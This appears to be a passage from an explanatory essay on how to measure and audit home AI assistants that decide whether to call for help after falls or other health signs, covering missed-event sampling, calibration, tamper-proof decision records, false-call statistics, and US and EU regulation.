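One way to estimate how many emergencies assistants miss is to check a random sample of the signs they would normally ignore. Suppose assistants in many homes ignore 10,000 faint thuds but ask "Is everything all right?" after 500 similar ones, chosen at random. If two of those 500 checks find someone in trouble, the assistants probably missed about 40 people among the 10,000. The true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 140, so the sample would need to be larger. People should agree to the extra questions beforehand. Randomly withholding calls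 the assistant would otherwise make would be far harder to justify.

Knowing how a call turned out doesn't fully show whether it was right, either. If the woman in Case A is standing when the crew arrives, she may never have needed them, or she may have got up only because the assistant kept talking to her.

### Who gets the blame for a mistake

A developer also has its own reasons to prefer some mistakes over others. In the earlier made-up example, a justified ambulance call did 1,000 points of good and a false one did 100 points of harm, so the threshold for calling was 9%. Suppose the company counts a missed death double, because of lawsuits and headlines, but bears only a tenth of the harm from a false call. Its threshold would fall to 10 in 2,010, or 0.5%, and it would train the assistant to make many calls that aren't worth making.

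Companies face the opposite pressure, towards silence, when silence is hard to notice. A man wrongly told that he may have dementia could complain publicly, but nobody will sue because an assistant didn't bring up a memory problem. The same company might therefore build an assistant that calls too many ambulances in Case A and says too little in Case B.

Keeping the threshold for action separate from the model would help. The model would estimate the probability of a health problem, and a setting outside the model would determine how high that probability must be for each level of response. The person could then choose how often they want to answer questions, and the ambulance service could have a say in when devices call it. If the company instead trains the model directly on what to do, the company's own preferences become part of the model, where nobody can easily see or change them.

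### Calibration and personal baselines

This separation works only if the probabilities are informative. Yamin and colleagues found that most models were poorly calibrated even though they ranked patients well. They suggest having clinicians review a modest number of local cases and then choosing the threshold that works best on those. A model that estimates a 30% probability when the true figure is 10% can still be useful if its error is consistent.

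A threshold chosen in one setting can fail badly in another with a different base rate. The main set of cases that Yamin and colleagues used had one emergency for every eight other patients. Suppose a model learns from cases like these and correctly gives a certain sign a 50% chance of being an emergency. In homes where only one sign in 1,000 is an emergency, the odds are about 125 times lower, so the same sign would mean about a 0.8% chance. Developers can correct for this with simple arithmetic, provided that emergencies and ordinary events look the same in both places.

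Knowing the person can improve the estimate further. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella scored answers against what each user had said in earlier conversations, about one in four answers that had seemed safe were unsafe for that user. Advice to fast, for example, is riskier for someone with an eating disorder. If the woman in Case A stretches on the floor at eight every morning, an assistant with a record of that habit can treat it as normal, and treat finding her there at three in the afternoon as more concerning.

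For signs that develop slowly, the assistant can compare the person with their own past. Suppose the man in Case B used to repeat a question about twice a week. By chance alone, one week in 60, or nearly one a year, would have six or more repeats. Two such weeks in a row would happen by chance in about 1.4% of years. But real bad weeks cluster, because a cold can last two weeks, so the assistant should look for a longer run before it says anything.

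If the assistant keeps updating its idea of what is normal for its owner, it can miss a slow decline, because he may seem only slightly worse each month and never bad enough to mention. If he agrees, it should also keep a fixed record from when he first got it and compare him with that. A new assistant has no such record yet, and if his memory was already failing when he bought it, the one it makes will make the problem look normal.

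## How could its judgement be audited?

To judge an assistant's decisions, an auditor needs to know what the assistant had observed at the time, how confident it was, and what happened afterwards, including when it stayed silent. US and EU rules require tests and incident reports for some emergency detectors, but they probably don't cover a general assistant that notices illness by accident.

### A record of one decision

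Suppose the woman in Case A falls at 14:14, having told the assistant in advance what to do if she doesn't answer. With invented figures, the record might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signs received | 14:14:00: thud in the kitchen, then no movement. Microphone and motion sensor working |
| Estimated risk | 5% chance of an emergency |
| First check-in | 14:14:20: "Are you okay?" No answer in 20 seconds. Risk now 43% |
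| Second check-in | 14:14:40: lights flashed, question repeated. No answer in 20 seconds. Risk now 70% |
| Rung chosen | 14:15:00: emergency services |
| Rule applied | Her own instruction of 3 March for when she doesn't answer |
| Software and settings | Model version, threshold for calling, and who last changed it |
| Outcome | 14:27: crew found her on the floor with a broken hip |

The assistant should log each decision as it makes it and have no way to edit the entry later. A language model that explains a decision a week afterwards can give convincing reasons that played no part in it. Somebody else has to report the outcome, such as the crew, her son or the woman herself.

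Separate entries help an auditor find the cause of a mistake. If the woman was only stretching and didn't have her hearing aids in, 5% may have been a fair estimate, and the problem was that she couldn't hear the check-in. If only one in ten of the cases the assistant rates at 43% turns out to be an emergency, its probabilities need correcting. If it called at a risk of 1%, the auditor should ask who chose that threshold.

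In Case B the record would cover months. It would include the dates when the man repeated a question, whether the assistant had heard and answered him the first time, what he had said he wanted to know, and what the assistant told him.

### Looking at silence

An auditor who checks only alarms can learn how many were real, but not how many emergencies the assistant missed. In the earlier example of 1,000 people in their eighties, the device missed two falls among the 933 people it didn't flag. An auditor who checked a random tenth of the 933 would have an 81% chance of finding neither fall.

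Sampling the riskier decisions more heavily works better. An assistant that makes several decisions a second can't record them all, but it can record every decision to stay silent when the estimated risk exceeded a low threshold, such as 0.1%, plus a small random share of the rest. The auditor then examines the riskiest of these most closely. The random share matters because a detector that missed a fall entirely would have put the risk near zero.

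The record alone often won't show whether anyone was hurt. Auditors can find out at the time through random check-ins, and ambulance and hospital data can help later. Suppose ambulance crews found 300 people on the floor in homes with an assistant, and the assistant had raised an alarm for 210 of them. That would suggest a sensitivity of 70%.

The true figure is probably lower, because ambulance records include every alarm that brought an ambulance but only those missed falls for which somebody else called one. If another 60 people lay on the floor for an hour until a neighbour helped them up, the assistant caught 210 of 360, or 58%. Regular phone calls to a random group of households, like the follow-up in the Cambridge study, could find those 60. Coroners' records would add the people who were found dead.

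### How many user-years are enough?

False calls are easier to count, but a good device makes so few that a short trial may record none. In that case, the rule of three puts the true rate below 3 divided by the number of user-years observed, with 95% confidence. If false calls occur at random at rate r, the chance of seeing none in T user-years is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3.

To show that its assistant makes fewer than one false call per 100 user-years, a company needs about 300 user-years with no false calls, for example from 300 people using it for a year. With one false call, the company needs about 474 user-years, and with two, about 630.

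A fairly good product could easily fail this test. If it made one false call per 200 user-years on average, a 300-user-year trial would have only a 22% chance of producing no false calls. Even a product that passed could make up to 10,000 false calls a year among a million wearers.

Each group of users needs its own count of false calls. If 3% of the 300 participants had very dark skin, those nine people would provide nine user-years. Even if there were no false calls among them, the upper limit on the group's false-call rate would be one per three user-years.

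### What a company should publish

A company can choose definitions that flatter its product, so each measure needs a fixed one.

| Measure | What to count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| False calls per user-year | Calls to emergency services where the crew found no emergency | The company includes time when users had the feature off |
| Missed events | Emergencies found through linked records, follow-up calls and random check-ins | Nobody looks for them |
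| Delay | Time from the event to the call, including the slowest cases | The clock starts at the alarm, after a slow detection |
| Share of check-ins cleared | Check-ins that the person ended by answering or moving | Injured people say "okay" out of habit |
| Overridden refusals | Times the assistant contacted someone after a no, with the reason | The software logs a refusal as "unclear answer" |
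| Disclosures to third parties | Every message, recording or record that someone else received | The company counts messages but not relatives who open the log |

The company should break down each measure by age, skin tone, language, disability and dementia, because an average can hide a serious failure in one group. For example, speech recognisers make more errors with people who have dementia, so some of their check-ins recorded as unanswered may be ones where the person replied and the assistant didn't understand.

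To do this, somebody has to know sensitive facts about users, such as who has dementia or dark skin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, makes this easier. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, companies may now process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first consider synthetic or less sensitive data, and they must limit access to any sensitive data they use and delete it promptly. They don't have to look for bias this way. Recruiting a panel of volunteers who agree to share these details would be simpler than collecting them from every household.

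### What staged tests can show

Staged tests let an auditor change one thing at a time. An actor could repeat the same fall with a television on, with a visitor in the room, or while speaking in a strong regional accent. The assistant should respond differently only if the change gives it a reason to. A set of written or recorded scenarios allows the same comparisons and can include cases too dangerous to act out.

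The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published for comment in August 2026, suggests assessing such devices roughly as doctors are assessed, with exams and then supervised practice. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's account, lists ten possible areas to test. Several suit a home assistant, including how long it takes to escalate, whether it reassures people too readily, and how well it copes with dialects and accents. A device can fail by escalating too much as well as too little.

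Staged tests can't measure how often the assistant would raise a false alarm over an ordinary year, or how someone's answers change after a hundred check-ins. A company can train its model on published scenarios, so an auditor should keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly.

The next stage in the FDA paper includes shadow deployment, in which software runs on real cases but nobody acts on its output. In a hospital this is fairly safe because staff are already looking after the patient. At home, a shadow assistant might record a woman lying on the floor and do nothing. A safer trial would send its alarms to a staffed monitoring centre, which would check on her, while the auditor compared what the assistant would have done with what the staff found.

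### What US clearance examines

Google's Loss of Pulse Detection went through an existing regulatory route. FDA's *Classification of the Photoplethysmograph Analysis Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022) put software that analyses light-based pulse readings in class II, for devices of moderate risk. According to Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2790*, makers must test the algorithm clinically, show that users can interpret its output, and summarise the clinical tests in the labelling.

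The FDA cleared the feature in February 2025 as "substantially equivalent" to an earlier Fitbit product that warns wearers of a possible irregular heartbeat. The earlier product never calls anyone, but the summary prepared by Fitbit, a Google subsidiary, describes the two products' intended use as the same (FDA, 2025). The comparison makes sense for the sensors and software, but the summary doesn't cover whether the benefit of a justified ambulance call outweighs the harm of a false one.

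The summary reports one emergency call per 75 person-years of everyday use. At that rate, a million wearers would produce about 13,000 calls a year, well below the earlier estimate of 46,000 false calls. *Loss of Pulse Detection has received U.S. FDA clearance* (Shi, 2025) reports that Google already offered the feature in 14 countries, so the data probably came from abroad. The summary doesn't give the total person-years or the number of calls that were for real emergencies, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error.

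It also replaces the impossible interval for the detector's daily specificity in the product's instructions with one of 99.804% to 99.999%. This corresponds to between one false call per 1.4 user-years and one per 270 user-years.

There is little evidence on how skin tone affects the watch's accuracy, even though the watch works by shining light through skin. Only 4 of the 135 people in the main study were in the darkest skin-tone category. Even if the watch had caught a simulated arrest in all four, the true miss rate for that group could be as high as 53%.

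After clearance, the maker must report some malfunctions and any deaths or serious injuries that the device may have caused. It usually doesn't have to report an unnecessary ambulance call that hurts nobody, and it may never hear about a cardiac arrest that the watch missed.

### The wellness boundary

The FDA doesn't check whether makers of low-risk "general wellness" products follow the rules on device testing or on reporting adverse events. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a product loses its general wellness status if it names a disease, claims clinical accuracy, or gives alerts that recommend specific medical action.

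A wellness product may still suggest seeing a professional. At a town hall for manufacturers, an FDA official gave the example of telling someone that their resting heart rate had been high for a few days and that they should check with a doctor if they didn't expect it. The product can't name a condition, call a reading abnormal or give ongoing alerts to manage a disease.

In Case B, the most defensible wording was a plain count of how often the man had asked about bin day. Such wording is also the most likely to keep a product on the wellness side of the boundary. The boundary therefore encourages companies to describe what happened without diagnosing it, which is good for the man, but it also frees companies on the wellness side from the duty to report what goes wrong.

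A wellness product doesn't necessarily become a medical device when it alerts other people. One of the FDA's examples is software that alerts a relative or healthcare provider to someone's unhealthy eating, and the agency doesn't consider it a medical device. The FDA decides whether a product is low risk by factors such as whether it breaks the skin, is implanted or uses lasers, not by who receives its messages.

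The guidance has no example about detecting falls. Makers of wellness products don't have to publish the evidence that their readings are accurate, though the FDA encourages them to and may ask for a summary.

### Dates and duties in Europe

EU medical-device law requires makers to assess their products, monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. The AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including automatic logging, and providers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These are the closest existing rules to a compulsory decision record, but the Act doesn't list the fields an auditor of Case A would need.

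The July amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. If a company puts a stand-alone system on the market before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only if the company later modifies it substantially.

The European Commission proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act, but legislators rejected this in May, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. A separate revision of the device rules is still pending. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes it as an effort to simplify the rules while protecting patients.

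Under the changes described in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), AI in machinery will only have to meet that sector's safety rules. A home robot that counts as machinery and makes no medical claim could therefore avoid the AI Act's logging duties.

The list of high-risk uses covers software that sorts emergency calls or decides whom to treat first, but it doesn't clearly cover a home assistant that decides whether to place a call.

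### Robots, alarm centres and ambulance dispatchers

ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014) is the main safety standard for personal care robots. It covers robots that fetch things, support people's movements or carry people. A revised edition for service robots was awaiting final approval in June 2026. According to ISO, the revision sets conditions for physical contact between robots and people and excludes medical applications. A robot could meet those conditions and still fail to respond when the woman is lying on the floor.

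Telecare standards come closer to measuring whether people get help. Europe's EN 50134 series covers alarm equipment, and the British telecare industry's voluntary standard has long expected centres to answer 97.5% of calls within a minute. But that minute starts when the alarm reaches the centre, so a centre can meet the target even if a detector takes an hour to detect a fall or misses it.

Emergency centres have less control over what reaches them. The US National Emergency Number Association (NENA) has published a standard with guidance on unconventional ways of contacting 911. But NENA's technology chief warned in Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls* (2025) that centres may still lack procedures for automatic calls. Some American centres reported up to 30% more calls in two months after the Android side-button shortcut changed, according to NENA's *Update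 on Android Emergency SOS Feature & Accidental 9-1-1 Calls*.

9to5Mac's *Apple and others need to consult emergency services over automatic SOS calls* reports that the European association EENA wants companies to consult emergency services before launching features that call them automatically. The two sides could also use the consultation to agree on what data to exchange. If each automatic call carried a code for the device and software version, and the call centre sent back a code for what the crew found, companies could no longer claim not to know their false-call rates, and an auditor could spot a bad update within days.

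### An assistant that notices by accident

US and EU medical device rules depend heavily on a product's intended use. A company that sells a speaker for music and recipes has no reason to test whether it can detect strokes, although the model inside may recognise slurred speech and suggest an ambulance. Since nobody designed the speaker to do this, there may be no measurements of how often it works.

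The FDA's August paper could eventually narrow this gap. It classifies functions by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care would count as directing action, even in a product sold only as a source of information. A "talk to your doctor" disclaimer may not change that. The paper also suggests that clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs after a product is released. For a home assistant, the sample would have to include inputs that led to no output.

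The FDA's discussion paper applies only to medical devices and changes no policy. It leaves open which functions count as devices, and some AI systems that act independently may not, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Formal policy could take months or years. Hundreds of comments had arrived by November, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). In January, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, had said in an interview that the agency wouldn't shut down tools like ChatGPT over an inaccurate answer when they simply provide information (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026).

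Under the AI Act's new enforcement rules, the EU's AI Office oversees AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and it can carry out inspections. That could include a smart speaker from OpenAI that runs OpenAI's own model. But the office can enforce only the duties the Act imposes, and few of those apply to a speaker outside the high-risk categories.

A rule could instead depend on what the assistant does, requiring any company whose home assistant contacts other people about health signs to keep decision records and publish the six measures. But a company might avoid the paperwork by training its assistant to ignore illness. If the rule covered every always-on assistant used in more than a certain number of homes, ignoring illness would not exempt a company. Complying would also cost much less than full device clearance.

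### Keeping records without exposing the household

The records that make an audit possible could also harm the people in them. A log of the woman's falls shows when she is home alone, and a relative could use it to argue that she belongs in a care home. If the log includes sound, it may also hold her visitors' conversations.

Storing records on the device reduces the danger. The assistant could keep the decision record and a short clip around each health sign, delete the clip after 30 days unless the owner chooses to keep it, and send the company only monthly counts. It might upload an encrypted copy when it calls for help, in case a fall has broken the watch. The owner should be able to read the log and delete entries, but each deletion should leave a mark so that an auditor doesn't mistake a deleted false alarm for a day without alarms.

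Counts alone can't show whether a thud was a fall, so an independent auditor also needs the full records from some homes. The auditor, not the company, should choose those homes at random and ask for permission. People who agree may be healthier or less concerned about privacy than those who refuse, which would bias the results. A separate body could match the records to hospital data by name and pass on only coded entries, so that neither the company nor the auditor sees both a person's identity and their medical history.

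Case B is harder to audit because, if the man has told the assistant not to look for signs of memory loss, there will be no record to show whether it would have noticed his decline. His wish not to know should outweigh the auditor's need for data, and the auditor can instead study people who have agreed to memory monitoring.
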